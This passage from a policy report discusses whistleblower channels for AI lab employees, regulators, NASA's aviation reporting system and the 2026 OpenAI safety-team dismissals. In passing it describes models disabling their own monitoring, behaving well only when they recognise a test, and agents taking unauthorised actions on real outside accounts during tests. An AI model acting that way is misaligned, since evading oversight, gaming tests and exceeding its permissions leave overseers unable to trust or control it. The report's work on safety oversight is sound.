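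| EU AI Office | Online tool with inbox | Yes | Three designated staff | Document requests, model tests, sales restrictions, fines | Receipt in 7 working days; feedback in 3 to 6 months |
| SEC | Online, by post, or through a lawyer | Yes; a lawyer is necessary for an award | SEC enforcement staff | Subpoenas; lawsuits and fines | Little until the case ends |
| NRC | Phone, letter, or an inspector at the plant | Yes | A coordinator, then a review board | Inspections, fines, shutdown orders | Letters, if it has an address |

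### Should internal reports go to a regulator automatically?

A company could design its reporting form to send every safety report to a regulator as well. The form would encrypt one copy for the company's case manager and another for the regulator, then send both at once. The regulator could publish a list of receipt numbers so that reporters could check that its copy had arrived. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Whistleblower Directive requires this, and employees who want a regulator to know must contact it separately.

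If reports were automatically copied to the regulator, a company would find it much harder to ignore an awkward one. An employee would not have to find the right agency or decide whether her worry was serious enough to report outside the company. If the regulator later wrote to the company, the company would learn nothing new about her, because it would already have her report and know that the regulator had a copy.

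The drawback of automatic copying is that the company always learns of the report at once. An employee who thinks her managers will delete the logs needs a regulator to demand them before they learn of the report, which only a separate line allows. For the same reason, the NRC does not tell an operator about an allegation if doing so could compromise an investigation. Automatic copying could therefore supplement a separate line but could not safely replace it.

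The volume of reports is a smaller obstacle than critics of broad reporting might expect. At the median rate in NAVEX's hotline data, five AI companies with 4,000 staff each would receive roughly 165 reports a year in total, not counting workplace complaints. If each report took a specialist two days to assess, the regulator would need 330 working days a year, or about one and a half full-time employees. A major incident could produce a surge, and a full investigation takes far longer than an assessment. The company should not decide which reports are workplace complaints, because it could label an embarrassing safety report as a personnel dispute. The reporter could choose the category on the form instead.

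The company's staff know how its tests work and where the records are, while a regulator may have only one or two people who could follow a technical report. That favours letting the company investigate first and having the regulator check its work, as the NRC often does. It also avoids a second round of interviews with the same few engineers, which would give them another chance to guess who wrote the report. Without this arrangement, several governments could also duplicate each other's inquiries, since New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

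Companies may object that automatic copies spread trade secrets and dangerous technical details. The risk is real, since a government database of reports about models' hacking abilities would attract spies. SB 53 requires OES to restrict companies' risk summaries to staff who need to see them, but has no such rule for employees' reports. If employees used the form only to say where the evidence is, most secrets would stay inside the company. California should also make clear that its exemption from public-records requests covers reports from every employee, because SB 53's wording refers only to covered employees.

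The effect of automatic copies on companies' own investigations is less certain. A company that expects the regulator to read its findings might investigate more thoroughly, but it might also route every reply through lawyers and avoid writing down anything worse than the original allegation. Some employees who want a colleague to fix a small problem quietly would probably stop using the channel. Ganz and Koch point to research in which companies improved their internal reporting policies after regulators took whistleblower protection seriously, but that research concerns strong external channels, not automatic copies. Regulators can reduce the temptation to avoid bad news by imposing smaller penalties on companies that find and correct their own violations, as the SEC often does.

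A delayed copy would avoid some of these problems. The regulator would hold an encrypted copy of the report that it could open only after a set period, and not at all if the reporter confirmed through her mailbox during that time that the company had dealt with the matter. Minor problems would then stay inside the company. For a report about a model due out in 14 days, the period could be seven days, which would leave the regulator a week to ask questions before the release. The reporter would also need the option of sending a readable copy at once, since some dangers are too urgent for a week's delay.

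### When the danger breaks no law

If whoever wrote the release report honestly and reasonably believed that the engineer's test was faulty, leaving out the result would probably not break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. But if the test was sound, the model can switch off its own monitoring, and the company might be about to release a dangerous model without having broken any law.

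The engineer could report this to California's Attorney General if she is a covered employee and has reasonable cause to believe the danger meets the law's high threshold. But LawAI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. He could forward her report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, none of which could easily stop a release within two weeks.

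The AI Office has more room to act. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. Under Articles 92 and 93, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It does not first have to prove that the company broke a rule. However, the risk must be on a scale that matters to the whole EU, and the evaluation takes time.

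California's Attorney General can still write to the company and ask whether any test showed the model disabling its monitoring, and what the company did about it. Without a suspected violation, he may not be able to force an answer. But SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not they are made in public. A large developer that knowingly gave him a false answer about such a risk could face a civil penalty, even if it had broken no law until then.

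## What could an independent expert body add?

An independent expert body could judge whether a technical warning is sound, even if no law has been broken. It could also hide who gave the warning, compare reports from several companies and alert the public without releasing secrets. It could not order a company to act. American aviation has had such a body since 1976, while in AI, nonprofits and government institutes do parts of the job.

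### What the body would do

If an engineer reports that a model switched off its logging, a regulator's lawyer may not be able to tell whether the model is dangerous or the test was faulty. Specialists who have built similar tests could ask how she set hers up and work out which further run would distinguish the two. If they found a simple mistake, she could drop the complaint before anyone accused a colleague.

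The body could also act as an intermediary for the reporter, as a lawyer or ombudsperson can, and describe the problem in its own words instead of passing on her text. She could report confidentially and rely on the body's discretion, or report anonymously with a membership proof.

An independent body that receives reports from several companies could spot patterns that no single company's hotline can reveal. Suppose one employee at each of three companies reports that a new model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Each company might dismiss the result as an oddity. A body with all three reports could look for a shared cause, such as a training method that all three companies use, and warn other companies.

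Saunders proposed a public warning that gives no details. Even this needs care, because there are so few frontier companies that the warning could still help identify who reported the concern. For example, "A new model can evade its monitoring" might point to the only company about to release a model, and then to the small team that tests that model's monitoring.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

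In October 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood their instructions for approaching an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. They told United, but it had no way to warn other airlines, according to NASA (2021). That December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following May. In April 1976, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA pays for and NASA runs. Pilots may hesitate to tell the FAA about something that broke its rules, so NASA, which does not regulate them, receives the reports and removes the names (FAA Safety Briefing, 2010).

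Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can all report an incident or a hazard. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. The reporter sends a form online or by post. Her name and contact details are on a section at the top, the identification strip.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The staff include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If the hazard is urgent, they send an alert without names to whoever could fix it.
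3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
4. NASA returns the strip to her as proof that she reported, and removes all identifying information from its own records.
5. Reports that the analysts choose for detailed study enter a public database without names. NASA destroys the originals.

The system is confidential, not anonymous, because NASA knows who the reporter is until it returns the strip. By law, the regulator, the FAA, may not ask for information that could identify anyone involved, and NASA may not release it. Federal rules also bar the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone, according to NASA (2016).

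Reporters get limited immunity as well. Suppose a pilot flies into restricted airspace by mistake, and the FAA finds out from radar. It can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She did not break the rule deliberately.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the skill or qualifications to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
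- She reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip lets the person who filed the report prove that she met the deadline. The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities without removing the names.

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, up from about 400 a month in the early days. By the end of 2023, it had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, roughly one for every 278 reports.

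Many of the resulting changes are small and practical. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake a closed area for one in use. After another alert, the FAA arranged to correct a chart whose holding pattern (the loop that waiting aircraft fly) did not match the controllers' version. Britain, Canada and Brazil have also set up confidential systems.

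These examples show that a body with no power to order repairs can still get them made, at least when the recipient agrees that something is wrong. But the examples come from NASA itself. They also don't show how many crashes the system has prevented, and aircraft, radar and training all improved over the same decades.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Pilots often report their own mistakes and fear a penalty from the FAA, which can promise not to impose one. AI employees are more likely to report a decision by their employer and fear retaliation from it. A regulator can punish retaliation afterwards, but only the company can promise not to retaliate. The closest equivalent to a pilot's immunity would be a binding promise by the company not to punish or sue anyone who uses the channel.

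Aviation also has programmes at individual airlines, in which the FAA and the airline usually work with a third party such as the employees' union. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 such programmes at 262 operators. Most AI researchers have no union to negotiate for them.

Removing a name protects a pilot fairly well because many other crews fly the same routes in the same aircraft, but it protects an AI tester much less if nobody else ran the same kind of experiment. The volume of aviation reports also helps protect pilots. NASA's system receives more reports in a day than the roughly 165 safety reports that five AI companies might produce in a year.

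Airlines use the same airports and charts, so a public warning about a confusing runway puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage. A report about an AI model may contain a trade secret or explain how to get past a safeguard, so an expert body for AI could publish summaries and statistics but not a searchable database of reports like NASA's.

Finally, an AI body would have to investigate disputed claims, which NASA's analysts do not do. They can send an alert about a wrong chart to the office that corrects charts. But a warning that a model's safeguards are too weak may go to the executives who approved them, and specialists may disagree about whether the safeguards are weak. The body would also need to keep talking to the reporter for weeks, so giving the reporter an anonymous mailbox would work better than destroying their contact details.

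### Proposals and services for AI employees

Kevin Frazier, a law professor, proposed an AI safety hotline in a 2024 *MIT Technology Review* article. Employees would describe a worry in confidence to volunteers who understood AI safety, such as doctoral students and retired industry staff, and learn whether it seemed serious. This would help employees who wanted a second opinion before making a formal report. Volunteers would cost little, but a company could reasonably ask how the hotline would stop them from sharing its secrets or using those secrets in their next job.

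AIWI's Third Opinion avoids most of that problem because its users leave out confidential information. According to AIWI, the employee helps choose the independent experts who answer her questions over a secure platform. She could ask how to tell whether a model that disables logging in a simulated office would do so in a real one. The experts could explain what evidence to look for, but not whether her own test was sound, because that would depend on details she had to leave out.

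Besides its escrow and lawyers, Psst offers encrypted reporting from any country, including those with little whistleblower protection, according to Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*. It encourages workers to submit emails, test results and meeting notes that can support a claim without their testimony. It can pass a concern to a regulator, an academic or a public interest group, and it is building relationships with intermediaries who can assess a report's credibility without exposing its author. A worker should still speak to one of Psst's lawyers before uploading anything, because her employer may treat taking documents as misconduct.

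Government institutes have technical staff and a public budget. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading companies and has shown it is willing to publicise bad results. According to Representative Casar's office (2026), the institute disclosed in August 2026 that agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two unauthorised actions involving real outside accounts and services during its cybersecurity tests. The US Commerce Department has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments set up their institutes to study and test models, not to handle reports from company staff, so the institutes would need new procedures and probably new legal protections for staff who report concerns.

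| | What it may receive | Who pays | Can it compel an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety hotline (proposed) | Concerns described in confidence | Volunteers would give their time; the remaining costs would need a funder | No |
| Third Opinion | Questions without confidential information | AIWI, a nonprofit project | No |
| Psst | Accounts and supporting documents, with legal advice | Psst, a nonprofit | No, but it can pass a concern to a regulator |
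| Government institutes | Models and test information that companies agree to share | Taxpayers | Not by themselves; their access has rested on voluntary agreements |

A company can also use an expert review to deflect questions. In August 2026, U.S. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of its agents' cybersecurity incidents. His office complained that OpenAI had not released them and had instead pointed to assessments by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit. An expert body should therefore publish what it asked to see and what the company refused.

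Redwood Research also opened a hotline in 2026, but for messages from AI systems and not from employees.

### The OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026

Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed, had been METR's technical contact for its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak's colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and worked to persuade AI companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

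OpenAI was promising outsiders more access at the time. On 12 September, Altman said it was "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026). About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after that. Koch leads AIWI and is a critic of OpenAI, but the sequence of events is not in dispute.

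When the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it added that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. It said its decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). OpenAI has not publicly said which documents or messages were involved.

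Korbak gave a different reason. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to Koch, Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had done this work in coordination with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

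Wang says her case concerned a sensitive email she opened by accident, not contact with evaluators. An executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She says she told the executive within minutes of opening the sensitive one.

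All three denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about OpenAI's newest models becoming harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at the company had raised this with them.

The two sides disagree about the rules as well as about what happened. OpenAI said the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both descriptions could be partly true, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information and also tell an employee to help an outside investigator, without specifying how the rule applies to that task.

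A written list of what METR could see would have made the dispute much easier to resolve, because an investigator could have compared it with what Korbak sent. If OpenAI only told him to cooperate, he had to judge each message himself, and a manager could later disagree. Outsiders do not know which happened, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced an existing rule or changed one. The three asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

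Anonymity would not have helped Korbak, because his employer knew he was in contact with METR. But his dismissal could deter others from making contact anonymously. Employees who see a colleague lose his job after he was assigned to talk to evaluators may conclude that doing so on their own initiative is far more dangerous.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* instead named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as "embedded assessors", whose staff work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but wrote that the arrangement did not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many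 AI safety researchers thought the arrangement fell far short of the promise.

### What an agreement would need

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms on which the nonprofit will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. These terms offer a starting point for an agreement between a company and a body that receives reports, although Transluce will assess tests rather than receive concerns from staff.

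The agreement should first list what employees may disclose. The list could include test identifiers, results, risk assessments, descriptions of safeguards and the names of internal documents. It would exclude model weights, training code, customer data and instructions for making weapons. Every employee and contractor should be able to disclose what is on the list without a manager's approval, since asking for it would identify them. The company should promise not to sue or discipline anyone who stays within the list, and give staff the right to enforce that promise themselves.

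Without such a list, an employee has little legal protection. Federal law protects a person who gives a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer cannot count on that protection if she sends the secret to an expert nonprofit to report a danger that breaks no law.

People will make mistakes even with a good list. If the engineer sends a log that contains a few lines of training code, the body should delete the code and tell the company what kind of material it received, without saying who sent it. The promise against punishment should cover such mistakes.

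The security arrangements have to protect both the company's secrets and the reporter. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides on its premises, which makes leaks less likely. But OpenAI could monitor those devices, so they would be a poor way to receive anonymous reports. The body should receive reports on its own system, accessible over Tor, and inspect evidence on the company's system. It should request records in large batches so that its requests are less likely to reveal who made the report.

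Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A reporting body could accept the same screening if the company had to give written reasons for each refusal, since otherwise the company could keep out its toughest critics.

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. A permanent body would need steadier funding. If one in ten of the five companies' reports needed another 40 days after the initial two-day assessment, the work would take about 1,000 days a year, or four to five full-time specialists. Several companies could easily share that cost. They should pay several years in advance, by a fixed formula, into a fund none of them controls, so that no company can cut the budget after a report it dislikes.

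Conflicts of interest can also come from sources other than money. An evaluator that needs a company's models for its own research may avoid offending the company, and a specialist may hope to work there. The body's staff should hold no shares in AI companies, disclose recent employers and stay out of cases involving those employers. They should also wait for a set period, perhaps a year, before taking a job at a company they have investigated. The body should publish the names of its donors, including any who campaign against AI companies.

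A deadline would turn the company's courtesy into a duty. For a model due out in 14 days, the agreement could run as follows:

1. By day 2, the body decides whether the report is plausible and asks the company for records.
2. By day 7, the company replies in writing. It must state what it checked, what it found and who takes responsibility for the answer.
3. On day 8, if the reply is missing or inadequate, the body takes the matter to independent directors.
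4. By day 11, the directors explain in writing whether they will delay the release.

The third step has a precedent. If Transluce cannot settle a dispute about access or redactions with OpenAI's staff, it can take the dispute directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. The agreement could not force the directors to delay a release, and a lawsuit over a missed deadline would take far longer than two weeks, so the body's main leverage would be its right to speak publicly.

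Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last term would make a reporting body ineffective in the engineer's case, because her model is still internal during the two weeks when a warning could do the most good.

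OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it, but less so for a test result missing from a release report, because the public can safely be told about the gap while the company looks for the result.

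The agreement should therefore let the body speak publicly if the company misses its deadline, or if the body still believes there is a serious danger after the directors reply. The company would have 48 hours to ask the body to remove secrets or hazardous details, but it could not have the conclusion removed. A first statement might be short: "We have asked this company for records about a safety test. It has not supplied them." The body should say whether it has confirmed the underlying claim, publish the company's answer with its own statement, and correct the statement just as publicly if it proves wrong.
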